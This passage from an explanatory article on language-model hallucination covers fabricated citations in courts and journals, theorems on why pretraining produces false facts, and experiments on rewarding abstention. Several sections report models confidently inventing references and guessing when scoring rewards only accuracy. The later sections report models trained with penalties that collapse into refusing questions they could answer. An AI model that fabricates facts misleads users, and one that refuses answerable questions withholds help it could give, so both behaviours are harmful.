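The tasks also differ. A model writing a short literature review can choose well-known works that it remembers accurately. On HalluHard, half of the research questions come from obscure papers, and the follow-up questions ask for more. In Fan and colleagues' separate test of 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain when asked about a fictitious paper or artwork than about a real but little-known one, which suggests that obscurity matters. A model may have just enough information to attempt an answer when asked, for example, for the identification number of a real paper with six citations.

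Queen and Zou also list hallucinations in niche fields and invented software packages as weakened but not expired. So the newest models may well cite real works in an ordinary literature review but still get a reference wrong in a specialist field.

The Stanford citation test doesn't measure whether the newest models describe their sources correctly, and the fall in fabricated references isn't evidence that they have improved at this. Search cut GPT-5.2's bad references by more than three quarters, but the share of its claims with a correct reference that didn't support them hardly changed. A large improvement since HalluHard is still quite possible, given how much search helped Opus 4.5.

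Some evidence from medicine suggests that the problem remains. In 2024, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reported that language models widely used for medical assessments couldn't back up their claims with references. More than two years later, Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reported on research in which even the most advanced models frequently cited the wrong medical papers. Those papers could all be real, so models may make this error often even if they now almost never invent papers. The research also offers a new verification method that might reduce the errors.

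Published error rates often describe models that people have already replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days (almost 16 months) old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. HalluHard's results are now about a year behind the leading models.

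### Invented sources in courts, consulting and journals

People keep submitting invented references even as the best models produce fewer of them. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

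In October, *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) put the number of court cases with sanctions at over 2,000. The two figures may count different things, since a court can discover a fake citation without sanctioning anyone.

Even after being caught citing fake cases, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, according to Masnick in *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt.

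Consulting firms have had similar trouble. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 12 June 2026) described hallucinations found throughout a report by KPMG, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, warned that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. Hetzscholdt counts a refund given by Deloitte, another large firm, among the costs of AI errors.

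*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports the largest count, from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Nonexistent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in papers whose style suggested AI assistance. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

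The rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to a study led by Columbia University and described in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Many of the fabricated references appear in review articles, which doctors use when writing treatment guidelines.

These numbers measure real harm, but they can't give an error rate for a current model. The number of invented references that come to light depends on several things at once:

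references taken from models × share invented × share nobody removes × share someone later finds

Only the second factor, how often a model invents a reference, describes the model. If that rate halved while authors took 24 times as many references from models, the number of invented references would still rise twelvefold.

Even the share of sources that are invented is an average over many models. Court filings rarely include the name of the model that produced a fake case, and the lawyer may have used an old or free one. Papers published in 2025 can contain references that an author got from a chatbot a year or more earlier.

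People also vary in how carefully they check sources. A psychologist whose published paper contained false references told Retraction Watch that she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. She said hallucinated sources kept appearing as she refined her drafts with various tools, including AI. She deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. A more cautious author using the same tools might have published no false references.

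The last factor changes once judges, opposing lawyers and journals start to search for fake references. They then find more, including some that had gone unnoticed for months. Automated audits like Yin's can check millions of references that no person would have looked up.

Most of these searches look for invented works, because a database can quickly show whether a work exists. They are much less likely to catch a real case or paper that a model has misdescribed. If a lawyer's brief cites *Brown* for a deadline the court never set, an opponent may well notice, but will probably assume the mistake was the lawyer's own.

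## Why does learning to predict text produce wrong facts?

To predict text well, a model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen. For facts such as birthdays, almost all of those statements are false, so the model produces falsehoods when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this happens even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof covers models that have had only pretraining, and a model can avoid these errors by abstaining.

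Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the problem with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write "tuna sandwich". But if a model used the same probabilities to write sentences about what named people had for lunch, nearly all of those sentences would be false.

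Hallucinations come from training a model to match how often things occur in text. People often blame them on generating one word at a time, but Kalai and Vempala note that this makes no statistical difference, though it may cause extra errors in practice. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so training a model to predict the next word is the same as training it to predict whole documents.

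### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid. They prove that any language model can do the simpler task, and that its mistakes there set a minimum for the errors in the text it generates.

The training text is a sample from a larger source, in which each statement has some frequency and no statement is false. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible but false ones. Let *G* be the generated error rate, which is the total probability that the model gives to false statements.

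To use the model as a classifier, we look up the probability it gives to a statement. If this is above 1 ÷ *E*, the classifier accepts the statement as valid, and otherwise it rejects it. We then test the classifier on a mixture in which half the statements come from the source and half are false ones picked at random. *M* is the share it misclassifies. The theorem is

*G* ≥ 2 × *M* − *V* ÷ *E* − δ.

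The last symbol, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the classifier accepts and how often those statements occur in the source. This kind of calibration is different from the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which can be perfect even when δ is large.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1 ÷ *E*, while the statement makes up 1 ÷ (2 × *E*) of the test. Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to *G* as to *M*.

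The classifier can also reject a valid statement, typically because the fact was missing from the model's training data. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1 ÷ *E*, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most *V* ÷ *E*. But a calibrated model generates rejected statements, as a group, as often as they occur in the source. Valid statements account for little of that probability, so false ones must account for the rest.

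Suppose the source gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often. With 365 possible dates each, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays but only the names of the other 200 people, so it spreads its probability for each of them evenly over the year. Every date for these people then has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier rejects them all.

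It is wrong about the 200 true dates among them. These are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so *M* is 10%. The table compares this model with one that says "I don't know" instead of guessing. We count "I don't know" as a valid statement.

| | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate, *M* | 10% | 10% |
| Valid statements ÷ false ones | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Miscalibration, δ | 0% | 20% |
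| Minimum error rate from the theorem | 19.7% | none |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0% |

The abstaining model makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it outputs "I don't know" 20% of the time, an answer the source never produces.

Pretraining discourages this kind of miscalibration. For each piece of training text, the model gets a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that text. The abstaining model gives the 200 real birthdays a probability of zero, so its penalty would be infinite if one of them came up. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if δ isn't zero, the model could lower its average penalty by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. Training therefore tends to bring δ close to zero.

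OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this argument. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. But choosing between four letters is very different from writing free text, so this is only indirect evidence.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the facts missing from a training text, but a method from Alan Turing can estimate how common they are. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

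Suppose we remove one birthday statement at random from the training text. If that birthday appeared only once, the remaining text no longer contains it. The share of statements that give such a singleton fact is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will contain a birthday the model has never seen. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. If it has to answer these questions, it can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. So the pretrained model gets at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

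The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how many people the text leaves out, so it would hold even if the model remembered every singleton correctly. In practice, a model may also forget a birthday that appeared only once, which would add to its errors.

The 20% is also a share of statements, not of people. Kalai and colleagues describe it as 20% of "birthday facts" appearing once, which is easy to misread, but their formal definition divides by the number of training examples. If 200 people's birthdays appear once each and another 800 people's appear ten times each, the singleton rate is 200 ÷ 8,200, or 2.4%.

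The full theorem has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

*G* ≥ *S* − 2 ÷ *W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ,

where *S* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and *W* is the number of wrong answers available for each question (the smallest such number, if it varies). For birthdays, *W* is 364. If *S* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of 18.0%. One million examples give only 7.7%, so the simple "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets.

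Kalai and colleagues also prove that the minimum can't be much higher. With 100 million examples, some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

The theorem requires that no pattern links a person to a date. Formally, each correct answer is random and independent of all the others. The questions must also appear in the same proportions as in the training text. If users asked only about famous people such as Albert Einstein, the model could make far fewer errors.

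Adding abstentions such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem still holds. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote the text, but the facts they lacked are different from the ones the model lacks.

The 20% is hypothetical. To calculate an error rate for a commercial model from the theorem, we would need to know the singleton rate of its training data, which developers rarely release.

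Researchers have therefore tested the idea on small models whose training data they control. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns studied how hallucination varies with the singleton rate and calibration. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support their theory. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models, concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well.

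### Why spelling escapes and birthdays don't

The minimum error rate is low whenever a model can learn to tell valid statements from false ones. It can do this for spelling and grammar because the same patterns recur throughout the training text. "Greetings" appears often in that text and "Greatings" hardly ever. The model can also apply a grammatical rule to a new sentence.

A model can learn a fact through repetition even when no rule predicts it. Nothing about the name "Australia" implies that its capital is Canberra, but training text mentions capitals so often that their singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once, is practically zero. The model has neither a rule nor repetition to help it with the birthday of someone who appears in only one obituary.

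A language model can learn a pattern without learning the fact that goes with it, so it can state a wrong fact in a well-formed sentence. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers follow the learned pattern that the words should start with P, G, G and B, but neither gives the Production Guild of Great Britain, which the letters can stand for.

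Legal citations work the same way. The volume number in "347 U.S. 483" is partly predictable, because volumes appear in order and the year of a decision narrows the choice. But no rule gives the page number, 483. A model can learn it for *Brown v. Board of Education* because many documents cite the case, while the page number of a minor county case may appear once or not at all. The same applies to docket numbers, which courts assign when someone files a case.

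Kalai and Vempala expect few titles of books and papers to be singletons, because other texts usually mention them too. The singleton theorem therefore doesn't explain why older models invented so many titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that those models stored the titles poorly, since a neural network is a less reliable record than a database. The page number of a particular claim in a paper is more like a birthday, because other texts may never mention it.

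Many scientific facts fall between the two extremes. A model that has learned some chemistry can identify which of two untested compounds is more promising, even without certainty about either. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to such cases in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They point out that the original assumptions leave practically no room for discovery, because they give every unseen statement the same very low probability of being true.

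In their version, if each plausible candidate a model proposes has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average. If the chance is 10%, it produces nine false statements for every true one.

They also trained open models on materials and gene regulation data, varying the singleton rate. Models trained on more singletons correctly predicted more results from after their knowledge cutoffs. So the same tendency to go beyond the training text that produces false birthdays can also produce new, true statements, as long as the field has patterns to learn.

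### Weak models, hard problems and false text

Some errors occur even though the training text contains everything the model needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is 1, but in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Language models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so DeepSeek-V3's error came from a weakness in the model.

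An extreme case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. If half of such sentences are about a man and half about a woman, the model must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on.

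Kalai and colleagues list three other causes, including problems that take too much computation, such as decrypting a message without the key. Another cause is that some questions differ too much from the training text, so the model may respond to a familiar version instead. They suggest this could happen when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

The training text also contains false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and a model that imitates the text will repeat some of them. The theorems assume error-free text, so real pretrained models probably make more errors than the minimum the theorems give. Post-training reduces some of these falsehoods.

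### Is hallucination inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes much further than Kalai and colleagues, concluding that language models free of hallucinations are "mathematically impossible", regardless of their size or training. To assess that claim, we need to look at what the best-known theorems prove.

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model generating text without a prompt will make false statements about arbitrary facts at roughly the singleton rate or higher. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for every computable model, some computable set of correct answers exists that the model fails to match on infinitely many questions. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most collections of possible languages, no model that generates text token by token can learn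 from valid examples alone to produce every unseen valid statement and no invalid ones.

The theorem in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" applies to calibrated models. Post-training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful, so Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. This example disproves the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a chatbot. Unlike a language model, it also has an exact list of the questions it can answer.

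Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and prove that any model that produces statements outside its training text will almost certainly hallucinate. Most unseen statements are false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them will mostly be wrong, and one that concentrates on a few has no way to choose the true ones. A model can avoid hallucinating only by never going beyond its training text, for example by abstaining when it hasn't seen the answer.

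They also generated short texts with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced texts that weren't in its training data, the more often human and AI judges rejected its output. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment is weak evidence about factual errors.

**Computability.** Xu and colleagues use an argument that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. They take a list of all possible questions and a list of models. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once, and a small change to the argument makes each model wrong infinitely often.

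Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers in this proof solely to contradict the models, so the proof can't be used to estimate how often a model gets the date of a treaty wrong. Their formal definition also counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside sources such as databases.

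In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues give another computability proof that hallucination is inevitable, with similar exceptions. They offer two "escape routes", one of which uses retrieval.

Infinitely many failures can also be too rare to matter. If a model failed on every question longer than a billion characters, it would fail on infinitely many questions that nobody will ever ask. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as we like, even though infinitely many failures remain. They conclude that the data or the algorithm, not computability, is to blame when hallucinations cause trouble in practice.

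This is compatible with the singleton theorem, because Suzuki and colleagues assume there is no shortage of training data, and birthdays missing from the training text are such a shortage.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that outputs only "I am a language model". It never hallucinates, but it is useless because it lacks breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid statements. Their theory treats a "language" as the set of all valid statements, and the model must identify the right set among many possible ones. Valid examples alone often can't rule out a larger set that also contains false statements.

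The theorem applies only if the model must eventually cover every valid statement it hasn't seen. That is a strict requirement, and a chatbot can be very useful without meeting it, since it doesn't need to know everyone's birthday. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a model can achieve both goals if it receives examples of invalid statements, at least for any collection of languages that can be put in a numbered list. They see this as a reason to expect feedback in post-training to reduce hallucinations.

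Researchers have since studied what happens if a model is allowed to make some errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) limits only how often a model hallucinates and ranks collections of languages by the hallucination rate they require. Some collections remain impossible whatever rate is allowed. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that hallucinations help a model achieve breadth, and that the model can minimize them but not eliminate them.

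These theorems show that a model that learns only from a limited set of true statements can't have both complete coverage and perfect truthfulness. They don't show that a chatbot must give a wrong date when it could answer "I don't know". To avoid wrong answers without losing right ones, a model would have to abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong, which is much harder than abstaining often.

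### What more data and larger models change

More training text fills some of the gaps. If it includes a birthday that was missing before, the model can learn it, and if it repeats a birthday the model saw once, the model has a better chance of remembering it.

But new text also brings new one-off facts. A newspaper archive twice as large mentions many more people, some of them only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. If that share stayed at 20% for birthday statements, a calibrated model's minimum error rate would also stay at about 20%, even though the model could state far more birthdays correctly.

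The share applies to questions whose variety grows with the training text. More data can keep raising accuracy on a fixed set of questions, because the set doesn't gain new obscure people as the text grows. Progress on a test like AA-Omniscience is therefore compatible with the theorem.

A larger model can store more of the facts in its training text and represent more complicated rules, so it should make fewer of the errors caused by a model being too weak. But it still can't recall a birthday that the text never mentioned. This fits the AA-Omniscience results for open-weight models, where size was linked to accuracy but not to the hallucination rate, though post-training also affected those results.

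Making a model larger doesn't remove every computational limit either. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of *n* characters that can be made from two letters. The list has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a quadrillion when *n* = 50. Adding layers makes a model more powerful, but not enough to keep up with a list that doubles in length with each extra character.

Search can supply a fact that the training text left out. Even a database built only from the training text can help with facts the model learned poorly, such as the titles of papers. If neither contains the fact, the model must still either guess or answer "I don't know". Post-training can make either response more likely, depending on which one scores higher.

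## Do training and testing reward guessing, and what happens when the rewards change?

Most widely used tests award no points for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. When researchers changed the rewards in training, small open models made far fewer errors, but they usually also gave fewer right answers, and a few stopped answering altogether.

### Why a guess never loses

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday guesses 10 September. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores

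(1 ÷ 365) × 1 + (364 ÷ 365) × 0 ≈ 0.0027.

"I don't know" scores 0. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 27 points and gives about 9,973 false birthdays, yet it ranks above a model that always abstains and makes no errors.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any test that gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining is never the best response, because some answer always has at least a small chance of counting as correct and an abstention has none.

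This kind of marking can affect a model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is plain accuracy, it directly favors guessing. Developers also compare versions of a model on public tests and keep the data and methods that score best. Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss this second, indirect effect.

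### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The tester announces a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each error. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its answer is worth, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

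This is positive when *p* × (1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, or *p* > *t*. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the announced threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Points deducted for an error | Average score of an answer with an 80% chance | Average score of a birthday guess |
|---|---|---|---|
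| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −8.97 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience is the case where *t* is 0.5. A tester can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

Penalizing errors is an old idea. The engineer C. K. Chow published the threshold rule in 1970, and some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric".

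The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but an invented load limit for an elevator could kill someone. Stating the penalty in the test lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain when unsure of an elevator's load limit, instead of settling on one level of caution for everything.

### Nine of ten popular tests give no credit for abstaining

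In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten tests behind four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Those nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. On SWE-bench, answering "I can't find the bug" scores zero, the same as submitting a broken fix.

The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

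Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would get a perfect score on this measure.

The survey is good evidence about the best-known tests of 2025, but the count of nine slightly overstates the problem. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and there is rarely a reason to abstain. The survey also predates AA-Omniscience.

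### What frontier models do when told the penalty

The 2026 *Nature* version of the paper adds an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the SimpleQA questions, along with a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

The table shows the effect when the questions didn't mention any penalty. The figures for wrong answers are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the published net score from the published accuracy.

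| Model | Right answers per 100, without and with the check | Wrong answers per 100, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

With the check, GPT-5 avoided about 30 wrong answers but lost 7 right ones. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all of them.

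Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. When errors carried no penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points. When each error lost 1 point, the original check raised every model's net score. The technique therefore raised scores under both rules, though partly because the researchers adapted it to the first.

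Stating a penalty of 1 point per error also helped without any check. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But the models didn't become cautious enough for larger penalties. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Paying a model to abstain

The *Nature* experiment changed only what the models were told, while *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the training rewards of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

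TruthRL uses a common training method called GRPO. The model gives several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one reply is wrong and another is "I don't know". If only right answers earn a reward, both replies score the same, so training favors neither. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so the abstention scores above average and the model becomes more likely to abstain.

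The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory. "Knowledge gaps" refers to a different kind of training, which uses examples of questions the model can't answer.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Error share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 62% |
| Llama, rewarded only for right answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 63% |
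| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 40% |
| Llama, knowledge gaps | 19.9% | 33.5% | 63% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 73% |
| Qwen, rewarded only for right answers | 28.6% | 70.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41% |
| Qwen, knowledge gaps | 9.8% | 11.3% | 54% |

Rewarding only right answers produced more right answers and more wrong ones, and almost eliminated abstention. This is direct evidence that such rewards teach a model to guess. When trained with TruthRL instead, Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 43 fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones.

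In some cases, accuracy no longer dropped when the models also received relevant documents. On CRAG, the set of questions used for training, Llama's errors then fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Even so, about 40% of the answers the TruthRL models gave from memory were wrong. Some errors are expected, because the reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. But a model that judged its chances perfectly would be wrong less than half the time even on its most doubtful answers, and much less often overall.

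*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more generous reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, 1 point for openly expressing uncertainty and 0 for an error. A model could get the maximum score by never answering, but in practice the easiest way to raise its score is to keep the right answers it is confident about and change the rest. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

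In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two even smaller models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If an abstention earns *r* points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*) ÷ 2.

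| Points for abstaining | Chance needed to answer | Granite 2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen3 4B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the main pattern is clear. Before this training, Qwen3 4B with an "I don't know" option answered 65% of the questions correctly and 27% incorrectly. With the highest reward for abstaining, it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Granite, which started with less knowledge, stopped answering.

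### Training on a model's own knowledge gaps

For R-Tuning, the knowledge-gap method in the TruthRL table, Wei and colleagues had each model answer every training question 256 times to find out what it didn't know. If no answer was right, they made "I don't know" the correct response to that question. They then trained the model to imitate these responses, along with the usual answers to the other questions.

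The method made both models abstain more, but it also suppressed many right answers. Llama's errors fell from 53.1% to 33.5% of questions, but its right answers fell in almost the same proportion, so the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before.

One likely reason is that the labels reflect what the model could answer before training, and they stay fixed even as training changes that. The share of questions labeled "I don't know" also matters. In one version that Jha and colleagues tested, about 60% of the examples taught Granite to abstain, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the damage.

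On competition mathematics, that version of Granite got 21% right and 34% wrong. Another version, for which Jha and colleagues had labelled a random 30% of the examples "I don't know", got 35% right and 26% wrong. Random labels teach a model to say "I don't know" sometimes, which reinforcement learning can then reward, even though they can't teach it which questions it will get wrong. Without "I don't know" examples, Granite never abstained on these problems.

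### Penalties can teach a model to refuse everything

A serious objection to penalties is that they may teach a model that abstaining is safe in general, instead of teaching it which questions it can't answer. Granite abstained on every medical question, which supports this objection.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tracked the model's behavior on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Within ten training updates, its median probability of attempting one of these questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

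The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from those questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The same parameters control its responses to both kinds of question, so strongly training it to abstain on hard questions also made it abstain on easy ones.

Recovery is difficult because a model can't earn a reward for right answers it no longer attempts. Training usually also pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal. A larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 updates to recover.

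*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contain only errors and abstentions, so abstentions score highest. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

When training rewards a model for saying "I don't know", the model's average accuracy can determine whether it collapses into almost never answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, where it was right on about 70% of the problems it attempted. None of their runs collapsed when "I don't know" earned less than 70% of the reward for a right answer. With a high enough reward for abstaining, the model almost stopped answering, though it could solve many of the problems.

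The best reply to the objection is to separate learning to answer from deciding when to abstain. Che and colleagues had the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, and rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. Only after training did they apply a confidence threshold to decide when the model should abstain. The share of questions the 1.5B model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy also improved. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence that a model states in words.

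TruthRL also shows that collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues suggest that its penalty of only 1 point and easier training mixture protected it.

### The size of the reward is an unreliable control

In theory, a developer could choose a penalty to get any desired level of caution. Jha and colleagues' table seems to support this, but other experiments don't.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated TruthRL's training in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, giving −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for an abstention. They used three models and three question sets. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama answered 46% of PopQA questions when an abstention earned 0.5 points and 38% when it lost 0.5 points, although rewarding abstention should make a model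 answer fewer questions.

GRPO's arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose seven of eight sampled replies abstain, for 0 points, and one gives a wrong answer. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the spread of the scores. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because the larger penalty makes both its distance from the average and the spread nine times as large. A right answer in its place would get +2.65.

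When a model rarely answers a question, it therefore learns as though the penalty for every error were 1 point. Che and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4.5 points, which should require 82% confidence, would in this case encourage the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Developers can avoid this by not dividing by the spread.

Even that may not make a model follow an announced threshold. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues reported training Qwen3-14B, without this division, to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the question. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the model answered only about 2 fewer questions per 100.

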